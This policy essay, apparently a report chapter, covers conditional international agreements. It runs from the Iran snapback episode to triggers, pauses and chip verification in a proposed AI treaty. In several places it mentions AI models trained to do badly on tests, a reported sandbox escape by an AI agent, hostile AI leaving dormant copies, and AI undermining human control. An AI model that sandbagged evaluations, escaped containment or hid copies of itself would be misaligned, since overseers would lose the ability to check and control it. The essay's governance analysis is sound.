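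Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, mostly because they thought a state that had quit the deal was no longer a participant in it. Indonesia, which held the presidency that August, declined to act on the complaint, and so did Niger in September. The United States announced that the sanctions had returned, but almost nobody enforced them, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. Although the American reading of the text was not absurd, even an automatic clause needed a Council president willing to hold a vote and other governments willing to accept the result.

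### The European notification

The E3 had stronger standing because they had never left the deal. In July 2025, a few weeks after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, they offered a single, limited delay of snapback. In exchange, Iran would have to open direct talks with the United States without preconditions, resume meeting its obligations to the inspectors, and address its stock of highly enriched uranium. The E3 (2025) later called these terms "fair and achievable". An Iranian official would probably have found it hard to win support for direct talks with a country that had just bombed Iran.

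On 28 August the three governments notified the Council. The E3's *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général* (2025) lists Iran's breaches and the paragraph of the deal that each one violates. By May 2025, for example, Iran held 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, enough for about nine bombs if enriched further.

The Council voted on continuing the relief on 19 September, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the arrangement by six months and lost by the same count. The sanctions came back into force at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

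As a procedure, snapback worked. Two permanent members opposed the outcome, and in an ordinary vote either could have prevented it alone.

### Who decides whether a trigger is valid

Russia's representative told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Russia, China and Iran have maintained this position since, for two main reasons.

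One disagreement concerns the steps before the notification. Russia argued in a letter published by the United Nations (2025) that the process has to begin with a referral under the deal's dispute procedure. The E3 reply that they made such a referral on 14 January 2020, and that the EU official who coordinated the deal acknowledged it the same day. Russia objects that the Joint Commission never decided to open the procedure, and Iran objects that nobody completed it. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General, sets out both sides' letters.

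The E3 have the stronger argument. The deal lets any party refer a complaint without a decision by the others and judge for itself whether the outcome is satisfactory. The parties had also agreed in 2020 to take more time, and five years passed. The Council's resolution requires only that a participant *believes* there is significant non-performance.

Russia also argues that the E3 had themselves broken the deal and so had no right to enforce it. The E3 maintain that they always kept their commitments. But in October 2023, when the EU was due to lift its remaining proliferation sanctions under the deal, the Europeans kept them in place, citing Iran's breaches. The snapback clause doesn't require the complaining state to be in full compliance, so Russia relies on general principles of international law. No court has ruled on how those principles apply here.

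The drafters did not specify who would settle such disputes. In 2020 the Council's presidents effectively settled the dispute by refusing to hold a vote. In 2025 the presidency held one, and the UN Secretariat notified member states that the old resolutions applied again. Iran immediately protested that the Secretariat had no authority to do so.

North and South could avoid some of this trouble, because a research speed of 3.2 is easier to establish than "significant non-performance". They would still need to agree who may invoke the trigger, and whether a state that is itself in breach may do so. If South had expelled North's inspectors in October, North would have a reason to ignore South's complaint in November.

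### Sanctions without a referee

The restored resolutions freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals with Iran and penalise work on its ballistic missiles. They also provide for a panel of independent experts to report on violations. The panel never started work because the Council, which has to approve its members by consensus, never approved the Secretary-General's candidates, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

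On 17 September 2026 the United States proposed renewing the panel's mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal. They could do so because the reversed veto had covered only the return of the sanctions, and the ordinary veto applied to all later decisions, including those about the panel meant to monitor them. Russia's delegation argued that there was nothing to monitor, since Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and the subject had left the Council's agenda (Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026)).

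The American deputy ambassador gave a different explanation, that the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. The sanctions formally bind every UN member, but two of the five permanent members of the Security Council deny that they exist. France has said it will study other ways to enforce them. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one several governments set up for North Korea after Russia ended the UN panel on that country in 2024.

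An automatic start is not enough to make a common penalty work. The 2015 drafters could also have made the panel's appointment and renewal automatic, but that would still not have forced Russia or China to stop a shipment.

### What happened to the inspectors

Much of the deal's monitoring had ended before Iran was bombed. After February 2021, inspectors could still do the routine work that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, but they could no longer track other activities, including how many centrifuges Iran was making.

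On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel's bombing campaign began that day. By November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was, what state it was in or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

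The uranium is a bigger worry. The IAEA's estimate of 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60% dates from the day the bombing began. The agency can no longer establish how much there is, in what form or where, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that a second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear sites. In the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

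At that meeting the United States and the E3 accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring confused cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran has also cited the safety of its sites and an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear programme.

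Both accounts leave something out. Iran ended the deal's extra monitoring four years before Natanz was bombed, and it still owes the IAEA access under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the attacks stopped inspections that were still taking place, including the one planned for the 13th. A government that expects more air strikes also has a military reason to hide its uranium, because an inspector's report could help an enemy choose targets. Inspectors living beside a rival's data centres would also depend on the host's consent and on nobody attacking the site.

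### The deadline and the diplomacy

After tolerating Iran's breaches for six years, the E3 acted in August 2025 mostly because they were running out of time. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October, ten years after the deal took effect, and the right to invoke snapback would expire with it. The snapback process takes thirty days, so they had to notify the Council by about 17 September. Russia would also take over the Council's presidency on 1 October, and in 2020 unwilling presidents had stopped the American attempt at snapback.

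In their letter, the E3 described the approaching expiry as the context for their decision. Britain's representative told the Council that continuing sanctions relief would have permanently ended six resolutions on Iran and taken the subject off the Council's agenda. By then, the E3 could keep snapback as a threat only if the Council agreed to an extension, which any permanent member could veto. Each side offered an extension, but the E3 attached conditions that Iran had not met, while the Russian and Chinese draft attached none. Slovenia's delegate, who voted against that draft, wanted precisely defined conditions.

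Arms agreements often have expiry dates because states are more willing to accept limits that will end. Iran would probably not have signed without one. But the drafters could have tied the end of snapback to an event instead of a date. Elsewhere in the deal, they allowed certain sanctions to be lifted early if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. If snapback had lasted until the IAEA reached that conclusion, the E3 could have kept negotiating in October without losing the ability to use it.

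Critics of the notification believe that it wrecked the chance of a settlement. Al-Monitor (2025) reported at the time that it risked ending the most sustained diplomatic push on the issue, and China warned that it could throw away years of diplomacy "in one stroke". Iran made some concessions during the thirty days. On 9 September in Cairo it signed an agreement with the IAEA on resuming inspections, which Russia said covered even the bombed sites. Algeria and Pakistan wanted to give the agreement more time. But the sanctions would return unless the E3 declared the problem solved or the Council voted to continue the relief, and France said that Iran had still not disclosed where its enriched uranium was. In November the IAEA's board passed a resolution against Iran, which then declared the Cairo agreement void.

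The E3 defend their use of the clause by arguing that slower methods had already failed. Iran had rejected two compromise texts in 2022, and seven rounds of meetings in the year before the notification had settled nothing. Iran signed the Cairo agreement less than two weeks after the notification, which suggests that the threat had some force, though not enough to bring inspectors back to the enrichment sites.

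It is hard to say whether snapback made the war of 2026 more likely. Israel and the United States had already attacked Iran once while the UN sanctions were still lifted, so snapback was not necessary for a war. But it left the E3 with less to offer or threaten, because they had used their strongest penalty and can't reverse it on their own. The American representative assured the Council that diplomacy could still remove the sanctions, but that would require a new Council resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could each veto.

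## Conditional AI treaties: choosing the trigger and the response

When the E3 complained about Iran in 2025, they could point to 408.6 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. An AI treaty needs a number like that, or at least an event that both sides would recognise, but nobody has found a fully satisfactory trigger. The measures that outsiders can check fairly easily are poor guides to danger, and better ones depend on records that only AI companies hold.

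### From company promises to a treaty

In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and some two dozen other researchers called in the journal *Science* for AI companies to make "if-then commitments". A company would list the dangerous abilities it treats as red lines and the safety measures it will take if tests find any of them in one of its models. Holden Karnofsky developed the idea later that year in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In his main example, a company finds that its model could help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction, step by step. The company must then protect the model from theft and misuse, and delay the model until it can do so. People who doubt that AI will ever become that capable give up little by accepting such a promise, because it only takes effect if they are wrong.

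*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how lawmakers have since taken up the approach. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a plan that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. A voluntary EU code asks developers to define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines", which call for extra precautions, and "red lines", which can stop a model's development or release. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make such plans compulsory. But all these rules apply to one company at a time, and none would make a company in South stop because of something that happened in North.

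Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten turned the idea into an agreement between states in March 2025. Their Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the main recommendation of *International Agreements on AI Safety*, has four steps:

1. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set a compute threshold and revise it as methods improve.
2. Any developer training above the threshold submits to audits. Public testers examine the model during training, with access to its inner workings, while accredited private firms can check the developer's security and management.
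3. The institutes judge whether the model poses an unacceptable risk, through loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use.
4. If it does, the governments that signed the treaty ensure that the developer pauses.

The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and it could not work without the United States and China. Unlike several earlier proposals, it makes no exception for an international research laboratory.

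It leaves the institutes to set the threshold and define "unacceptable". An institute could ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated number. America's nuclear regulator has such a number for reactors, a yearly chance of core damage below one in 10,000. Engineers can estimate that chance from how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for an AI model. Britain's institute has warned that its tests can't certify a system as safe.

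There is also a gap between the third and fourth steps. The developer has to convince the institutes that its model is acceptably safe, but governments have to order a pause only if the institutes conclude that it isn't. While tests are as immature as they are today, an institute will often be unable to establish whether a model is acceptably safe. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals the paper reviews, would put the burden of proof on developers, though they admit that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. Luca Righetti would instead look for tests persuasive enough for politicians to act on, such as a controlled trial of whether novices can make a bioweapon with a model's help.

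It also matters which country's institute decides. An institute may be able to thoroughly test only models built in its own country, because testing requires security clearances and deep access. South would then have to trust North's institute to stop North's leading company just as it pulled ahead. The paper has no rule for resolving a disagreement between institutes, penalising a government that refuses to order a pause, or ending a pause.

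### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | Who can measure it | When it warns | How to get round it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Developers and cloud providers; outsiders partly, from chip sales and electricity use | Before training starts | Use more efficient methods, or split up the work |
| Tested capability | The developer, or an institute with deep access | During or after training | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to do badly |
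| Share of AI research done by AI | In practice, only the company | As takeoff begins | Choose a convenient definition |
| An actual incident | Whoever notices it first, often the company | After something has gone wrong | Keep quiet, or call it an ordinary fault |

Compute is the usual starting point because large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, and a regulator can calculate a run's size before the run begins. But size is a crude guide to how dangerous a model is. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws in America, Europe and China largely assumed that better AI would come from more pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to reasoning models, which do more computation for each answer. Researchers still disagree about whether a threshold should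 count computation that comes after pretraining.

Capability tests measure something closer to the danger, but small changes in the wording of the questions can change the results considerably, and no set of tests covers every way a model could do harm. A model that answers biology questions well may also be little help to someone trying to make a weapon.

The share of AI research that AI does is the most direct sign of takeoff, but also the hardest to measure. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up varied so much with the method that, if a treaty had set its trigger at a twofold speed-up, the analysts' choice of method would have decided whether the treaty took effect.

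Gomez and Machado propose eight criteria in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, including how severe the harm is and whether containing it requires several countries to cooperate. They would have countries alert each other immediately, before anyone confirms harm, if an AI helps with weapons of mass destruction, somebody steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. A developer whose weights have been stolen probably can't see what the thieves do next, so by the time there is proof of harm it may be too late to respond. Gomez and Machado also warn that rules written for single incidents overlook harm that builds up through many small ones. Some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, so a treaty that relied on company reports would miss them.

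Reports also take time. California gives developers 24 hours to report an imminent danger to life. New York gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, which is as long as North and South allowed for their entire response.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It set the terms itself, and no agreement required its rivals to stop too.

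The choice of trigger also affects how tempting it is to break the promise. A low compute threshold takes effect while the leading country's advantage is still modest, so that country gives up relatively little by obeying, but the threshold will often stop harmless work. A trigger based on AI's share of research should cause fewer false alarms, but North would have to stop when cheating has become most valuable. In the model of A and B, the later trigger would need a larger penalty.

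### How a compute threshold wears out

The training compute thresholds proposed for international agreements differ by a factor of at least 10,000. Among those that *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews, Miotti and Wasil suggest 10^21 FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10^23, Robert Trager and colleagues 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25. Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to train above 10^23, and nobody to train above 2.5 × 10^25. The EU and the US have set looser rules. The EU's AI Act treats models above 10^25 as posing systemic risk, and President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10^26. For comparison, OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, which it released in 2020.

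A fixed threshold on training compute becomes less effective each year because developers learn to do more with the same computation. If training efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a model that takes *C* FLOP to train today will take *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. For example, if efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP now will need 10^25/9, or about 1.1 × 10^24, in two years. A company could then train it while staying well below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

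A yearly tripling fits the older evidence. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated, from models released since 2012, that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The rate is probably higher now. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who believes that efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Cotra thinks it possible that methods are improving two to three times as fast as before, which would turn a yearly tripling into a ninefold (3²) to 27-fold (3³) gain.

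| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Gain in two months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.2-fold |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.4-fold |
| 27-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 1.7-fold |

Miotti and Wasil want governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Annual reviews might be frequent enough for the first row but not for the last. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. If each revision needs both governments' consent, the leading country can block it. The drafters could reverse the default, as with snapback, so that the threshold falls by an agreed factor every two months unless both sides vote to hold it steady. But a lower threshold covers many more developers, and smaller training runs are easier to hide.

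### The argument over perplexity

In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly debated a measure that sits somewhere between compute and tested capability. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of one, and learns to predict the next. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen before. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

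log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

Researchers also call this the pretraining loss, and lower is better. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures it on its own internal source code, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. Assuming natural logarithms, that score corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens.

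In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures and argued that all developers should use the measure to inform shared safety standards. He expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70, where a model is choosing between roughly two tokens, but he doesn't know what they will be. He therefore proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

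This is close to a conditional commitment among companies, with a trigger, a response and a condition for going further. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed it on 30 November. But as Constantin notes, they did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss. One is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of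 capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Mowshowitz points out that the perplexity of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that capability scores began rising faster at roughly the time reasoning models arrived. A perplexity trigger would have missed most of this progress. It would have worked better in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining began improving quickly again.

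Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among downloadable reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast (range 35% to 75%) as the capability of the best such models overall. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. They may not, because companies under a cap would put far more effort into everything it didn't cover.

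Kaplan's second objection concerns that shift of effort. He thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of producing AI that behaves in unintended ways, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) adds that, as a further side effect, companies could use the time to find better ways of training models.

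The remaining objection is that a company could make its model's score worse with almost no loss of capability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero. Since −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity is infinite too, even though the model could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick. But a company might also change how its model splits up text, or train it to predict several tokens at once, and it could be unclear whether that was cheating or ordinary engineering. Larsen and colleagues want competent auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company has hidden.

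Scores can also be misleading when companies are honest. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. For example, if two models predict a passage equally well, the sum in the formula above might be 900 for each. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens would then score 0.90, while one that splits it into 1,300 would score 0.69, inside Pachocki's window. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* corrects for this by adjusting scores to a common number of tokens, which here gives both models 0.90. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment would not be hard. It could become hard if the limit were already in force and the correction would move one company across it.

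Besides loss, Kaplan wants to track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues favour a perplexity limit as it stands, provided a reasonable third party acts as judge, but would prefer to combine it with other limits. A treaty that uses several measures must specify whether one is enough to trigger it. Suppose each of two independent measures misses 30% of dangerous models and flags 10% of harmless ones. If either can trigger a pause, the treaty misses 9% of dangerous models and flags 19% of harmless ones. If both are required, it misses 51% of dangerous models and flags 1% of harmless ones.

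Pachocki and Kaplan's exchange took twelve days and did not produce a limit. If North and South had postponed the argument until their pause began, it would have used up more than an eighth of the ninety days.

### False alarms and missed ones

Suppose a pause costs 1 whether or not the danger is real, a disaster would cost 100, and a pause has an even chance of preventing it. Pausing is then worthwhile if the probability of disaster, *p*, satisfies

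*p* × 0.5 × 100 > 1,

which means any probability above 2%. On these figures, a trigger that is wrong 19 times out of 20 is still worth obeying.

But the two governments would lose different amounts from a pause. If North has the lead and would lose 5, it will want the probability to be above 10% before it pauses. If the evidence puts the probability at 5%, South will want to pause and North won't, even though they agree on all the facts. North might have accepted the 2% rule in March, when neither side knew which would be ahead.

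Frequent false alarms also make governments less willing to obey the next alarm, so the most sensitive trigger isn't necessarily the safest. Suppose governments have a 90% chance of obeying the first call to pause, and each false alarm cuts that chance by a fifth. If a sensitive trigger catches 95% of real dangers but causes three false alarms before a real one, the chance that it goes off and governments obey is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8³, or about 44%. A less sensitive trigger that catches 70% of dangers and causes only one false alarm first has a higher chance of working, at 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 50%.

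### How to respond, and who declares the trigger

A false alarm does less damage if the response is graded. North and South could have a yellow line as well as a red one, as the Shanghai framework does. At a research speed of two, inspectors might start reading the logs daily, and neither side could begin a training run larger than its previous ones. The full halt would come only at a speed of three. This would give North some practice at complying while the stakes were still low.

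Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that the response to a loss of control should depend on whether an AI is actively resisting. For accidents, such as AI systems interacting faster than people can supervise them, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash. They act immediately, and people can reset them quickly. For an AI that deliberately undermines human control, he prefers a planned series of steps that people authorise, starting with monitoring and isolating the system. The most extreme step is shutting down power supplies, which would cause catastrophic damage.

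A short training pause is closer to a circuit-breaker than to the mobilisations of 1914, because developers can undo it and it threatens nobody. But it can be automatic only if the trigger is a numerical threshold. If the trigger is a finding of "unacceptable risk", as in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, somebody has to decide whether the risk is unacceptable, under heavy pressure from a government that stands to lose its lead.

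If either government can declare the trigger alone, the one that is behind has a reason to do so whenever it wants time to catch up, but if both must agree, the one that is ahead can refuse. A compromise might let either government start a two-week pause, with an independent panel deciding whether to extend it to ninety days. A limit of one or two such pauses a year would discourage frivolous use. Under any of these arrangements, whoever has to declare the trigger must be able to see the evidence for it, a requirement Gomez and Machado stress.

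### Ending a pause

North and South's pause ends after ninety days, and MacAskill's would end after one month. A fixed end date is easy to check and gives the leading country a reason to keep to the pause until then, but the danger may not have passed by that date. Pachocki would instead make further progress depend on reaching a safety milestone. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects that we don't know how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and are unlikely to find out soon. A pause that could end only with such evidence might last for years, and North would probably abandon it long before the evidence arrived.

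After an actual loss of control, Gruetzemacher would have responders eliminate the threat before relaxing their measures, because otherwise they would recreate the situation they started with. A hostile AI might have left dormant copies of itself on other machines, and ninety days could be far too short to find them all.

Unused progress also builds up during a pause. Researchers can keep finding better methods even if they can't use them in large training runs, and Larsen and colleagues expect very fast catch-up growth if a limit on models is later relaxed or broken. If efficiency triples each year, ninety days of new methods make the first run after the pause equivalent to one about 1.3 times as large using the old methods. If efficiency grows 27-fold a year, the run is equivalent to one about 2.3 times as large after ninety days and 27 times as large after a year. A state that broke the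 pause could use this advantage at once, so the temptation to cheat grows as the pause continues. Someone could also steal the methods and give them to a country outside the agreement.

Larsen and colleagues would limit research into better pretraining methods as well. That would shrink the backlog, though small experiments would be much harder for inspectors to count than large training runs. They point out that almost every way of slowing AI leaves some backlog, and that the extra time may still be worth having. Governments could lift the limits gradually, allowing somewhat larger runs after each successful round of tests.

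The treaty also needs a rule for what happens if the governments still disagree after ninety days. If training resumes by default, North can just stall until the pause ends. If the pause continues by default, South can hold North back indefinitely, so North may refuse to sign. A compromise might be easier to accept. On day 91, each side could resume training runs up to half the size of its largest run before the pause, and larger runs would need both governments' consent.

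## Verification in place before the trigger: the MIRI draft agreement

Whatever trigger and response North and South choose, each will need to know whether the other has stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, is the most detailed public plan for verifying this. It is closer to a ban than to a conditional commitment and has no trigger, but a conditional treaty would need much the same verification, set up before the trigger.

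### What the draft requires

Member countries would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that limit by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of these models, so the draft also forbids training an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would first check that the code used only permitted techniques. Smaller runs would need no permission.

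To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft counts them in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and submit a register of their locations and serial numbers, which it would update every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and the approval of the agreement's technical body. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

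At the declared sites, inspectors, cameras and meters would continuously monitor how the chips were being used. If that use couldn't be determined, the chips would have to stay off. If a country suspected a secret site elsewhere, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and officials could meanwhile search anyone who left. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

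The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, allow training to be spread across scattered sites, or improve AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could still rent monitored chips in member countries. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the project. A member could leave only after giving a year's notice and surrendering or disabling its large clusters, so a member that complied would gain little by leaving.

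### How quickly a cluster reaches the limit

The time a training run takes is

*t* = *C* / (*N* × *r*),

where *C* is the run's size in FLOP, *N* is the number of chips and *r* is the useful FLOP each chip performs per second. An H100 can do at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they reach 40% of the maximum, *r* is about 4 × 10^14, and 1,000 chips need 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI assumes 50% of the maximum with 8-bit numbers, which H100s process twice as fast, so its times are shorter.

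| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP at 40%, 16-bit | Time at 50%, 8-bit | When MIRI would have it under monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 9½ months | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 |

For most cluster sizes, inspectors on this schedule would arrive shortly before a forbidden run could finish. The largest data centres could finish one on the first morning, before inspectors arrived. Only people and meters already on site could prevent that. MIRI therefore wants governments to be tracking every cluster above 1,000 chips before the agreement enters into force. A country that used its full 120 days to register a 1,000-chip cluster could complete four forbidden runs on it in that time, or ten on MIRI's assumptions.

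Newer chips shorten these times. Nvidia rates its B200 at roughly 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so 1,000 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in 13 days instead of 29. Sixteen H100s have about the same computing power as seven B200s, so a single standard server with eight B200s would have to be registered.

A higher limit is much easier to police. North and South's pause applies only to runs above 10^27 FLOP. North would need about 320,000 hidden H100s, or 130,000 on MIRI's assumptions, to complete one in secret within the ninety days. But if one of North's companies had finished nine-tenths of such a run when the pause began, it could copy the partly trained model to a hidden site and finish it there with a tenth as many chips. So South's inspectors would need to watch the data leaving North's data centres as well as the chips inside them.

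### What each method can see

| Method | What it finds or prevents | What it misses | What a rival learns from it | Time to put in place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites | Location and size | None |
| Electricity records | Large loads that barely vary | Sites that resemble other industry or make their own power | Industrial power use | Short, if utilities cooperate |
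| Sales and customs records | Who bought most of the chips | Smuggled and resold chips | Customers and order sizes | About ten days for large clusters, in MIRI's plan |
| Human inspectors | How many chips a site has | What the chips are computing | Layout and equipment, perhaps code | Available now; joint checks at the gates within two years |
| Network limits | Large training runs across many chips | Training that needs little communication | The design of the network | Equipment exists, but nobody has settled the limits |
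| Devices on the chips | What each chip is computing | Chips without the device, or with a device the owner has altered | A great deal, if the device is insecure | Months for a weak version, two to five years for a strong one |

Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs chillers or cooling towers that are unusually large for the building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four of the smaller ones.

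A data centre uses nearly the same amount of electricity day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. MIRI suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has converted it into a data centre. Electricity records would not reveal a 100-chip site, because it uses about as much power as a medium-sized business.

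Sales records cover more chips but don't always give their location. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. MIRI estimates that smugglers may already have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and customs declarations won't accurately record those.

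Cloud companies' billing records can show how much computing each customer has used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an audit that multiplies a chip's top speed by its utilisation, the seconds it was active and the number of chips. A customer that ran 5,000 H100s for thirty days at 40% of their top speed would have used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the customer split the work evenly among six cloud companies, each would see less than 10^24 FLOP, so they would have to pool their records to find the total. The companies would report only twice a year, which is far too slow when a run can take days.

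Human inspections could begin now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), although they need a lot of staff and can't monitor everything continuously. The strictest audits, which combine surprise visits with continuous monitoring and taking sample chips apart, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". It would be easier to monitor what passes through a site's gates. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors stayed outside each other's former missile factories and weighed or X-rayed the lorries that came out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that rivals could set up something similar at data centres in under two years, largely with existing fences and cameras. The inspectors would point extra cameras at the racks to check that nobody added, removed or modified a chip.

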